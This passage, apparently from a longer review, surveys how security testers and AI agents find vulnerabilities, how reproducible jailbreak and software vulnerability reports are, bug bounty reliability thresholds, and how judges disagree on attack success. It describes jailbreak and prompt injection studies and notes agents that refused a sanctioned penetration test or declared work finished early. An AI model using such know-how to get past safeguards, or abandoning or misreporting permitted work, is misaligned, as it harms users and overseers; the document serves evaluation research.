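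*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) compared four methods on an open-source medical records system, following the design of a comparison that Austin and Williams made in 2011:

- systematic manual testing, in which people work through a planned set of tests,
- exploratory manual testing, in which they follow their own judgement,
- a dynamic tool, which probes the running program,
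- a static tool, which analyses the code without running it.

The static tool found the most vulnerabilities, but every method found some that the other three missed. The two manual methods found at least as many vulnerabilities per hour of work as the automated ones.

Unique findings alone do not show that an organiser should always mix methods. Suppose a system has 100 vulnerabilities and two people use the same method, each finding half of them at random. Each person will have about 25 findings that the other lacks. To show that adding a second method is better than adding a second person who uses the first method, a study has to measure both. The railway signalling experiment that Littlewood and colleagues analysed allowed this comparison because many people had used each method on the same planted faults.

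### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public record of security testers working on a shared target. In a penetration test, a client gives someone permission to break into its systems and report how they did it. Lin and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. Each had four days of access and could spend up to ten hours actively working. The researchers added no weaknesses to the network, so any the professionals found were already there.

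The professionals submitted 71 reports, of which one was false and one was a duplicate. The remaining 69 described 49 different vulnerabilities. Each person made 3 to 13 valid findings, including at least one critical vulnerability. The time people spent actively typing did not predict their success.

Eight of the ten testers found a remote-control device that let anyone operate a Windows machine, and six found a server-management device that still had its factory password. Lin and colleagues published the title of every finding, so the overlap can be worked out by matching titles. On that basis, about 40 of the 49 vulnerabilities appear on only one tester's list. Agreement between two testers averages about 10%, and roughly a quarter of the 45 pairs have no findings in common.

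Two easy vulnerabilities account for most of that agreement. An agreement of 10% corresponds to a detection probability of about 18%, so it would take 16 testers to bring the chance that all of them miss a given vulnerability below 5%. Without the two easy vulnerabilities, agreement falls to about 3% and the detection probability to about 6%, and it would take nearly 50 testers.

The network's size probably explains some of the low overlap. Nobody can examine 8,000 machines closely in ten hours, so the professionals had to choose where to look, and they could not find even easy faults on machines they never opened. Testers who all spend ten hours on one chatbot might well agree more.

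The list also shows that measured agreement depends heavily on how findings are matched. The two professionals with the most findings, 13 each, had no finding titles in common. Yet both reported the same make of server-management device, one for its factory password and the other for its outdated software. These two findings match if they are compared by insecure device, but not if they are compared by the fix needed.

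Three professionals reported that a user directory answered queries from anyone. They rated the problem medium, informational and high, respectively. The final ratings were low for the first report and critical for the other two. The titles of those two reports also mention data that the testers had obtained, such as a list of 27,000 users, so all three may have found the same flaw but exploited it to different extents.

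Chao's estimator gives a sense of how much the ten may have missed. With about 40 vulnerabilities found by one person and five found by two, it comes to

$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{40^2}{2 \times 5} = 144$$

That is almost three times as many as they found. But the estimate drops to 108 if two reports of exposed file listings, which the matching above treats as separate, describe the same problem. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the search was far from finished. About 58% of the 69 valid findings described something that none of the other nine professionals reported.

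### What a shared tool can hide

The network also contained an older server-management device with the same password weakness that six people had found on a newer one, but according to Lin and colleagues, none of the ten professionals found it on the older device. That device used encryption that modern browsers do not accept, and the professionals gave up when the page would not open.

If each of the ten had had an independent 60% chance of finding the weakness, as on the newer device, the chance of all ten missing it would have been about 1 in 10,000. They all missed it because they all relied on a browser, which is an example of shared difficulty. Ten more professionals with the same habits would probably have missed it too, and the combined null result would have looked more convincing.

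AI agents did find it. In these agents, a language model chooses commands, runs them on a computer and reads the results. Lin and colleagues built an agent called ARTEMIS and ran two configurations of it on the same network, counting only the first ten hours. Both got into the old device because they worked through text commands and did not need a browser. Relying on text commands also made graphical interfaces difficult for ARTEMIS, so it missed the remote-control weakness that eight of the ten people had found.

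The better configuration made nine valid findings and came second overall, ahead of nine professionals. This ranking depends on the scoring, which gave extra points for technical difficulty and severity. Two professionals made more valid findings, with 13 each. The agents ran on models from 2025, so the ranking is already dated, but the two devices remain a useful example of how testers with different tools can each find vulnerabilities the others miss.

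Three of the other agents reported nothing. Two had refused the task, and the third had stalled while mapping the network. An organiser who saw only the empty reports could have mistaken them for full searches that found no vulnerabilities.

Lin and colleagues then chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave hints at five levels of detail to one configuration of ARTEMIS, with up to two hours for each attempt, and it found all four at least once. The researchers concluded that it had trouble recognising what to look for rather than exploiting it, much like the developers who needed a warning. However, more detailed hints did not always help. ARTEMIS found one of the vulnerabilities with a detailed hint and with a slight one, but missed it with one in between. It had only one attempt at each level, so this could easily be luck.

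### Variation within one tester

In nearly all studies of human testers, it is hard to separate skill from luck. If tester A finds a vulnerability and tester B does not, B may be worse at finding it or may have been unlucky. To tell which, B would have to search the same system again without remembering the first search, which people can't do. An AI agent can start again with no memory of its earlier attempts.

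Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, used this to run 400 penetration tests against a server with three deliberately weak services. Four language models made 100 runs each, with the same instructions and a limit of 25 turns per run. The number of runs in which each model got into each service was:

| Model | Website | Remote login | File server | All three |
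|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92 | 92 | 85 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 63 | 61 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69 | 83 | 98 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44 | 42 | 79 | 25 |

Claude Sonnet 4's figures mostly reflect an outage at its provider, which cut short 39 of its runs. In the 58 unaffected runs, the model got into all three services every time. An earlier draft counted the errors as safety refusals, but an audit of the logs showed that the model had never received those requests.

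The other three models succeeded on all three services in 55% of their runs on average. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome at that rate is 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25, and the variance between the three models' success rates is 0.06. So about a quarter of the variation came from differences between models, and the rest from differences between runs of the same model. An organiser who ran each model only once could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

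People may vary less from one attempt to the next than these models did, but no one knows, because each person in the human studies made only one attempt. Some of the disagreement that those studies attribute to differences between testers must come from how much each tester's own results would vary between attempts.

A run also tended to go well or badly as a whole. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed the website in eight runs and the remote login in the same eight, each time giving up after wrongly concluding that the server was off. If its misses had been independent, it would have failed on all three services in about one run in a thousand. This is a good reason to treat a whole campaign as one trial, since 50 attempts that follow the same mistaken first step are not 50 independent searches.

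Qwen2.5-Coder usually failed because it declared the job finished before it had got into all three services, which happened in 52 runs. GPT-4o-mini did the same in 21 runs and ran out of turns in another 23. A report that gives only the outcome would not show whether a tester searched to the end or stopped early.

### Repeating a tester or adding another

Repeated runs help when the tester has some chance of success each time. Qwen2.5-Coder got into the website in 44% of its runs, so the chance that six independent runs would all fail is about 3%.

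Repeating runs helped much less with one follow-up step, which the instructions did not mention. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never tried it in 100 runs. By the rule of three, its chance of trying the step in another run is at most about 3%, a tight bound by the standards of human red teaming. But on an identically configured server, Qwen2.5-Coder tried the step in 57% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49%.

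A hundred failures by one tester can thus be strong evidence of what that tester will miss and almost no evidence of what the next one will. Erdem cautions that the models may not explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-Coder kept its whole conversation in memory while the others kept only recent exchanges, and GPT-4o-mini usually took more turns. Whether the model or the set-up made the difference, an organiser who changed it would have found what another hundred runs probably would not have exposed.

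More varied routes did not guarantee better results, however. GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of attack stages in its 100 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed 48, but Gemini got into all three services far more often. Variety is useful when it leads testers to weaknesses that others miss, but all of these sequences targeted the same three services.

### Known weaknesses, small groups and short searches

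A study can measure detection probability exactly only if all the vulnerabilities are already known. The 2013 experiment and Erdem's study both had a list of them, and both are likely to overstate how well testers would do against unknown weaknesses. Erdem's three vulnerabilities were deliberately simple, and the instructions named the stages of the attack in order, which revealed what kinds of service to try. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a live network, but the share of its vulnerabilities that the professionals found is therefore unknown.

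A small group of testers gives an imprecise estimate of how likely a vulnerability is to be found, even when the count of finders is exact. If one of ten professionals finds a vulnerability, its estimated detection probability is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Reducing the chance that every tester misses it to under 5% could therefore take anywhere from 6 to about 1,200 testers. The 40 or so vulnerabilities with one finder probably have an average detection probability below 10%, because the list leaves out equally difficult vulnerabilities that nobody happened to find.

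All the detection probabilities also depend on how long the testers searched. The professionals had ten hours, whereas a penetration test typically lasts one or two weeks, and they were submitting findings throughout. With another week they would surely have found more, and their lists might have overlapped more as they reached the same machines. The university's staff knew about the test and allowed actions that they would normally have blocked, so the professionals' success rates are higher than they would be on a defended network.

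## Whether a reported vulnerability works again, 2018 to 2026

When only one tester finds a vulnerability, as happened with about 40 of the 49 on the university network, everyone else depends on that tester's report. The system's owner usually has to reproduce the attack before fixing the vulnerability, and a second tester who can't do so may conclude that the first was mistaken.

### Crowd-reported vulnerabilities in Linux software

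*Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018) measured how often public reports contain enough information to reproduce a vulnerability. Five experienced security analysts tried to reproduce 368 memory errors in open-source Linux software. Memory errors are flaws that let an attacker crash a program or break into a system by manipulating what the program holds in memory. Of the 368, 291 had an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. To minimize the effect of their own hacking skill on the result, the analysts could use only the information in the reports and a fixed set of defaults for missing details, such as the standard installation commands.

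For the vulnerabilities in the catalogue, the results were:

| Information the analysts used | Vulnerabilities covered | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Least useful of five popular websites | 89 | 4 (4.5%) |
| Most useful of the five | 153 | 67 (43.8%) |
| All five websites | 287 | 126 (43.9%) |
| Every reference they could follow | 291 | 182 (62.5%) |

Pooling the five websites barely raised the success rate above the best single site's, but it nearly doubled the number of vulnerabilities covered and so the number reproduced. The analysts also reproduced 20 of the 77 vulnerabilities without a catalogue entry, for an overall success rate of 55%.

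Even after pooling, 95% of the reports lacked installation details and 88% lacked the software's configuration. These gaps were about as common among the successes as among the failures, because the defaults usually filled them. The trigger method, meaning the steps that set off the flaw, mattered more. It was missing in 50% of the failures and 7% of the successes. Every case without a proof of concept, the file or program that demonstrates the flaw, was a failure, but only because the analysts' rules counted it as one.

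The analysts then dropped the restrictions and spent another 2,000 hours on the 166 failures. They reproduced 151, which brought the total to 96%. In 74 cases the default trigger method had been wrong, and reports of similar vulnerabilities helped them find the right one in 68 of those. A failed reproduction was therefore poor evidence that a report was false, since at least 91% of the failures involved real vulnerabilities. That share would probably be lower for new reports from a bounty programme, because nobody has yet removed the mistaken ones.

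### Why a language model may not give the same output again

A program with a memory error will usually crash again if someone recreates the same conditions, but a language model may not repeat a failure under the same conditions because its output is partly random.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, without any jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers counted as a success. When it answered each request 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness, an AI judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that picking the best of many answers multiplies false positives. A judge that wrongly passes one harmless answer in 200 would pass at least one in a set of 100 about 39%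 of the time. (Whether an output is harmful at all is a separate dispute.)

Whether an attack works again also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that companies building on a model usually place before the user's first message. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and changed only this prompt, using short personality descriptions unrelated to safety. They tested three attacks on seven open models, with the randomness setting at zero so that chance would not explain the differences.

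In 18 of the 21 combinations, at least one personality made the attack succeed more often than in the default set-up. The largest rise was from 2% of requests to 58%, while in another combination success fell from 54% to 2%. No personality was safe or unsafe in general. The conscientious one produced the largest rise, but on the same model it left a second attack's success rate unchanged and raised a third's by only 4 percentage points. A tester who finds a jailbreak in one company's chatbot may therefore fail to repeat it in another company's chatbot that runs on the same model.

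Earlier turns in the conversation, connected tools and stored files can also change the output, and the vendor may change the model or its filters between two attempts. Anthropic warns in its description of Claude Fable 5's safeguards that its classifiers, the separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses, "might change over time".

Users have tried to track such changes themselves. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that ran from 2023 to 2024, where people voted jailbreaks up if they worked and down if they failed. They could change their votes later, so the totals gave some indication of whether a jailbreak still worked. But the votes didn't record which version of the model a person had used or how often they had tried, and many people presumably never updated their votes.

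### The reproduction rate and its interval

A repeated attack can fail by chance, so a report should state how often the attack worked over several attempts. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, because the model's earlier answers in a conversation can influence its later ones.

The attempt that led to the discovery should not count toward a vulnerability's estimated success rate. If a tester tries 100 different inputs once each, and each works 5% of the time, about five will work and the tester will report those. Their success rate will be 100% at that point but about 5% when the attempts are repeated.

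A success rate estimated from a few attempts is also imprecise. If an attack works in five of ten repetitions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. If the true rate were 19%, five or more successes in ten would occur only about 2.5% of the time, as would five or fewer if it were 81%.

| Successes | Attempts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 19% to 81% |
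| 10 | 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 50 | 100 | 40% to 60% |

The interval accounts only for chance variation under fixed conditions. A different system prompt or a change by the vendor could move the rate outside it.

### How unreliable attacks lower agreement

Suppose two testers think of exactly the same attack, which works 20% of the time, and each tries it once. Both succeed in 4% of cases, only one succeeds in 32%, and neither does in 64%. When at least one succeeds, both do only 11% of the time (4/36). Anyone comparing their findings would think they had searched in very different ways.

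More attempts remove most of this apparent disagreement:

| Attempts by each tester | Chance that a given tester succeeds | Chance that both succeed | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 49% | 24% | 32% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 51% |
| 10 | 89% | 80% | 81% |

The same effect lowers the detection probability. If a share $q$ of testers think of an attack, the attack works at rate $r$, and each of those testers tries it $k$ times, then

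$$p = q \times \left(1-(1-r)^k\right)$$

If $q$ is 30% and $r$ is 20%, a tester who tries once has a 6% chance of finding the weakness, and it takes 49 independent testers to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%. If each tester tries ten times, each has a 27% chance of finding it, and ten testers are enough. Asking testers to repeat promising attacks that failed can therefore be much cheaper than hiring more testers, though it takes time they could spend on new ideas.

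### What bounty programmes ask for

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's AI agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, announced in March 2026, accepts these attacks if they make the agent do something harmful or leak the user's data, and if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement sets no reproduction rate for other categories and excludes jailbreaks. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that issues must be "consistently reproducible", which is hard to reconcile with a 50% threshold.

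The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to make, and the threshold means little without that number. If OpenAI's staff made ten attempts and required five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time, and one with a true success rate of 60% would fail 17% of the time. With 100 attempts and 50 required successes, the 40% attack would pass about 3% of the time.

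A success-rate threshold saves staff from trying to reproduce attacks that rarely work. If an attack works 5% of the time, they would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. But the threshold also excludes attacks that could do real damage, because an attacker can reach many people with the same text. If 1,000 people's agents read a page with an injection that works 1% of the time, it will hijack about ten of the agents.

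Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) rewards universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that "reliably" get forbidden answers whatever the input, but it gives no minimum success rate. Accepted testers try to get answers to a shared set of harmful biological questions, and Anthropic pays up to $35,000 depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. OpenAI (2026) runs a similar private programme, the Bio Bounty Program, with a fixed biosafety challenge and a reward of $50,000.

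A jailbreak's success rate across many questions doesn't show how reliably it works on each one. If it gets answers to five of ten questions, it might always work on those five and never on the rest, or it might work half the time on all ten. Asking the questions again would help distinguish the two cases, because all of those five would succeed again in the first case but only about two or three of them would in the second.

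Anthropic gives its testers access to its most advanced model and the classifiers currently live on it. That makes the test realistic, but the target may have changed by the time someone checks an older report. Testers also sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers the question set and any jailbreaks they find, including ones Anthropic has already fixed. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the attacks without Anthropic's permission.

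In its draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, Anthropic treats reliability as a matter of degree. The severity rating rises as the capabilities a jailbreak unlocks become "easier to reproduce", and falls if an expert has to sort good outputs from bad ones. But Anthropic can raise the rating if an output is dangerous enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak is unreliable. For harms that need to happen only once, this seems a better rule than a fixed reliability threshold.

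### Published attacks, repeated by others

Researchers usually report an attack's success rate, the share of harmful requests on which it worked. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran each one under conditions as close as possible to the original, nearly always against GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The new success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The typical gap was 5.7 points in either direction.

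This is good agreement, but the procedure made it more likely. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published figure, a second AI agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. The agent did not check attacks that did better than published. In the six cases with the largest shortfalls, these repairs cut the average gap from 16.2 points to 7.6, so without them the overall average difference would have been somewhat below zero.

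The agents also depended on the original code. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one attack the difference was 48.6 points. The code mostly supplied details the papers had left out, such as default settings and retry rules. The software reports that Mu and colleagues studied had similar gaps.

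An attack that works again on the old model may not work on a newer one. When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks under the same conditions on ten models, the average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Success rates also varied widely between attacks. On GPT-5.1, six attacks never worked, while another worked on 94% of the requests.

*JailMeter* (2026) reports a similar decline for 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. It also reports that smaller models sometimes resisted attacks better than larger ones because they could not follow the complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. An attack that fails for this reason could start working if the developer later makes the model more capable.

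### Old jailbreaks on new Claude models

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI vulnerabilities, tests each new model against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5.

These figures come from 0DIN, which also sells a scanner for this kind of testing. The drop to 11 is partly uncertain, and Hall calls 11 a minimum, because the test ended early. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls, and access returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

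Hall does not give the size of the catalogue, so readers cannot turn the counts into rates. He also does not define what counted as working or say how many times each jailbreak was tried. The number of attempts alone could change the counts considerably. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work every time on one model and 20% of the time on the next, and a single success counts as working. The count would fall from 100 to about 20 with one attempt per jailbreak, but only to about 89 with ten.

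The decline is large enough that Anthropic's defences against known jailbreaks probably improved. But a vendor can train a model to resist known attacks, so the count is weaker evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet.

### What a report must contain

Mu and colleagues recommend that websites require certain fields in every vulnerability report. Most of the fields they looked for have a counterpart in a report about a language model:

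| Field in a software report | Share of the 368 reports without it | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 0.3% | Exact model version, with the date and time |
| Operating system | 23% | The app or developer interface, and any known filters |
| Installation | 95% | Connected tools, files and stored memory |
| Configuration | 88% | System prompt and randomness settings |
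| Proof of concept | 12% | Full text of every input, with any attachments |
| Trigger method | 26% | Order of the turns, including the model's replies |
| Evidence that it worked | 36% | Full outputs and the rule for calling them failures |

A report about a language model also needs to give the number of attempts, including failures, and the number of successes. If an AI judge decided what counted as a success, the report should name the judge and its version, because Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the judge could reverse the ranking of attacks.

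Missing settings are probably a greater problem in reports about language models than in reports about Linux software. Mu and colleagues' analysts could usually fall back on standard installation commands, but Park and colleagues found that even an ordinary system prompt can determine whether an attack works. A tester using a consumer app often can't see the system prompt or the filters, but can at least record the exact time so that the vendor can look up what was running.

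The counts also help the vendor check a fix. If an attack used to work half the time and the fix did nothing, the chance of five failures in a row would be only 3%. But if the 50% came from just ten attempts, the true rate could have been as low as 19%, and the vendor would need 15 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

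## Whether judges agree that an output is a failure, 2018 to 2026

To say that two testers found the same vulnerability, someone must first decide whether each of them found one. Reproduction rates depend on the same decision, since someone must judge whether each repeated attempt succeeded. The judge may be the tester, another reviewer or a member of the developer's staff, and in many studies of AI systems it is now a program.

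### Severity scores for software

Many companies rate software vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight questions, such as whether the attack needs a user to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 9.0 and above mean "critical". In principle, the score should not depend on the rater.

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) used CVSS to compare how accurately people with different training and experience assess vulnerabilities. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 experiment in which computer science students assessed 30 vulnerabilities less accurately than security students and professionals did. But even the two more accurate groups gave a broad range of scores.

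Wunder and colleagues then surveyed 196 CVSS users, who had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it. Each person rated four vulnerabilities from a set of eight. The researchers focused on three of the eight CVSS questions, which experienced raters had said often caused arguments.

Raters had the most trouble with "scope", which asks whether an attack can affect anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of five vulnerabilities, about 60% answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed", although the right answer by the official examples was "changed" for two and "unchanged" for three. Their answers therefore had almost nothing to do with the vulnerability. With that split, two raters picked at random give the same answer 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

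Some disagreements were more reasonable. One flaw lets malicious code run whenever somebody visits an affected page. Of the raters, 58% said the attack requires user action, since the victim has to open the page, and the rest said it does not. The official guidance supports the 58%, but about 30% of participants had never read the documentation. Those who consulted it while scoring did better. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference, although the 2020 experiment found that experience helped.

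Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their vulnerabilities again, mixed in with two they had not seen. The severity level changed in 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%), rising in 27 cases and falling in 24. Of these participants, 68% changed at least one of their two ratings, which is what one would expect if everybody had an independent 43% chance of changing each rating (1 − 0.57² ≈ 68%). So the inconsistency doesn't seem to come from a few careless people. But Wunder and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult cases, and ratings of ordinary vulnerabilities may be steadier.

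Two of the eight cases, a missing protection and a web server that disclosed its software version, do no damage by themselves. Several raters said these were not vulnerabilities. One rater admitted to answering one question arbitrarily to force a low score.

### Reviewers of red-team transcripts in 2022

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's language models to say harmful things. After each conversation, the tester rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers did not define "harmful", which they considered a complex and subjective concept, and let the testers decide what counted.

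Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.32 among the four raters (the tester and the three reviewers). It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted ratings of 3 or 4 as successes and the rest as failures, and to 0.55 when they also left out the tester's rating. They described this as poor to fair agreement.

The figure of 0.32 makes the disagreement look worse than it was because the researchers used Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters that treats a 3 against a 4 as just as serious as a 0 against a 4. Kappa for success or failure was 0.49. Testers reported success in about 35% of attempts. If every rater said "success" at that rate, then when one rater called a transcript a success, another would agree about 67% of the time.

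Raters may also have lacked the knowledge to judge some transcripts. Ganguli and colleagues note that it is hard to say how harmful instructions for making a weapon or a drug are without knowing about weapons or chemistry.

These results describe models from 2022 and judges who had no definition to apply. They don't show how well people agree when they have a written rule.

### Judges matched to the group under attack

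Researchers at Google DeepMind gave their judges more guidance. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, collected 8,360 conversations in which testers tried to make a chatbot break a specific rule in a written safety policy. Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely not broken" to "definitely broken", and explained their ratings.

Doctors and other medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. If the tester had tried to get hate speech or stereotypes about a demographic group, the judges normally came from that group. When two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read both explanations and gave a third rating, with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

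Agreement was still only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the ratings to broken or not broken. These numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2022 because the statistic, rules and conversations were different. But a written policy and better-qualified judges evidently did not remove the disagreement.

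The number of conversations that counted as failures did change. Judges from the targeted group said that the chatbot had broken the hate speech or stereotype rule in 45% of cases. For judges from outside the group, the paper's text gives 30% and its table gives 39%. The table's separate rates for outsiders are 41% for each rule, which fits neither total. Outsiders reported fewer violations in every version, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but could easily be chance for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Only 17% of these conversations had judges from both groups, so the comparison is mostly between judgments of different conversations.

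Members of the targeted group differed from outsiders in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were. They more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the user said something hateful and the chatbot failed to challenge it. Judges also disagreed about whether a fictional story could break the rules, and about whether the chatbot was to blame when a tester had tricked it.

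*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reported higher agreement among 17 people who rated the harmfulness of responses from four models. Alpha was 0.80 overall but ranged from 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The raters most often disagreed over whether a response was a refusal or a harmless answer, which does not affect whether an attack succeeded. Alpha can also be lower for a model that rarely produces anything harmful, because its ratings vary less, even if the judges disagree no more often.

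*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared nine US English-speaking judges with nine Mexican Spanish-speaking ones. In both groups, most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale. A disagreement that small still changes the result if the cut-off for success lies between the two points.

### When success rates can be compared

Researchers often use attack success rates to claim that one system is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rates often do not support such claims. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate for a wider population of patients. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

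1. State what counts as success, which harmful requests matter, and what access and resources the attacker has. These make up the threat model.
2. State how individual attempts combine into a result for each request, for instance whether one success in many attempts is enough. Together with the threat model, this defines the probability to estimate.
3. Check that comparing the two underlying probabilities would answer the question. Chouldechova and colleagues call this "conceptual coherence".
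4. Check that each measured rate is a valid estimate of its probability. This is "measurement validity". The requests must really be harmful by the definition in step 1, and the judge must apply that definition accurately.

A published comparison of two attack methods shows how a claim can fail at step 3. One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first produced 392 responses to each request and needed only one to succeed, while the second produced a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

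The requests themselves can be the problem at step 4. Another study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten of them about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that under OpenAI's policy, one of those ten was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed, so a model that answered the last two was not failing.

The judge can distort the rate too. Let $a$ be the true probability of success, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts. The expected success rate is then

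$$t \times a + f \times (1-a)$$

In one of their examples, attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge has $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ on the first system, and $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$ on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

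False alarms matter most on a well-defended system. If 2% of attacks succeed, a judge who counts 90% of those and 5% of failed attacks as successes will report a success rate of 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes will be false.

The argument applies to rates and comparisons, but a developer who wants examples of failures to fix can use a single convincing transcript.

### Eight judges of the same outputs

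*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Five gave their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or left the decision to an automated judge. Only 13 used human judges. The review covers self-described red teaming papers from major conferences, so it may not represent industry reports.

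Wan and colleagues then gave identical outputs to eight automated judges. The outputs were 2,080 responses from two attacks on two older Llama models. One judge looked for refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success, three were classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. The paper's first author also labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks by hand and counted 48 successes. For that attack, five of the eight judges gave these results:

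| Judge | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 |

A researcher who used the HarmBench classifier would probably conclude that Llama 3 was the safer model, and one who used OpenAI Moderation would conclude the opposite. The human labels show little difference. (The HarmBench gap is no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the OpenAI Moderation gap is.)

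All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses (89%), and they labeled 918 of those as failures. But they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that humans had labeled as successes.

Wan and colleagues identify three causes of disagreement between judges. Judges sometimes use different criteria. OpenAI Moderation, for example, has no category for misinformation, so it doesn't flag most fake news. Judges also make mistakes, as when OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The third cause is the cut-off for counting an output as a failure. When one GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted, but 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

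The human labels also depended on a choice of standard. A response to a request about weapons or hacking counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they would not work. A response to a request for fake news or insults had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke did not count. Another person could reasonably apply one standard to both kinds of request. Only one person labelled the responses, so the study doesn't show how well human judges would agree on this rule.

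Other data suggest that human agreement can be fairly high. Yujie Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, used a set of 400 responses that three people had each labelled as failed, partially successful or successful. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.82, but the set includes outright refusals, which are easy to judge. Mu also tested six automated judges on 330 harder responses that included no refusals. One widely used judge matched the human labels on 85.5% of these, but 35% of the successes it reported were false. The best of the six wrongly labelled 3.9% of the failures as successes.

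### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

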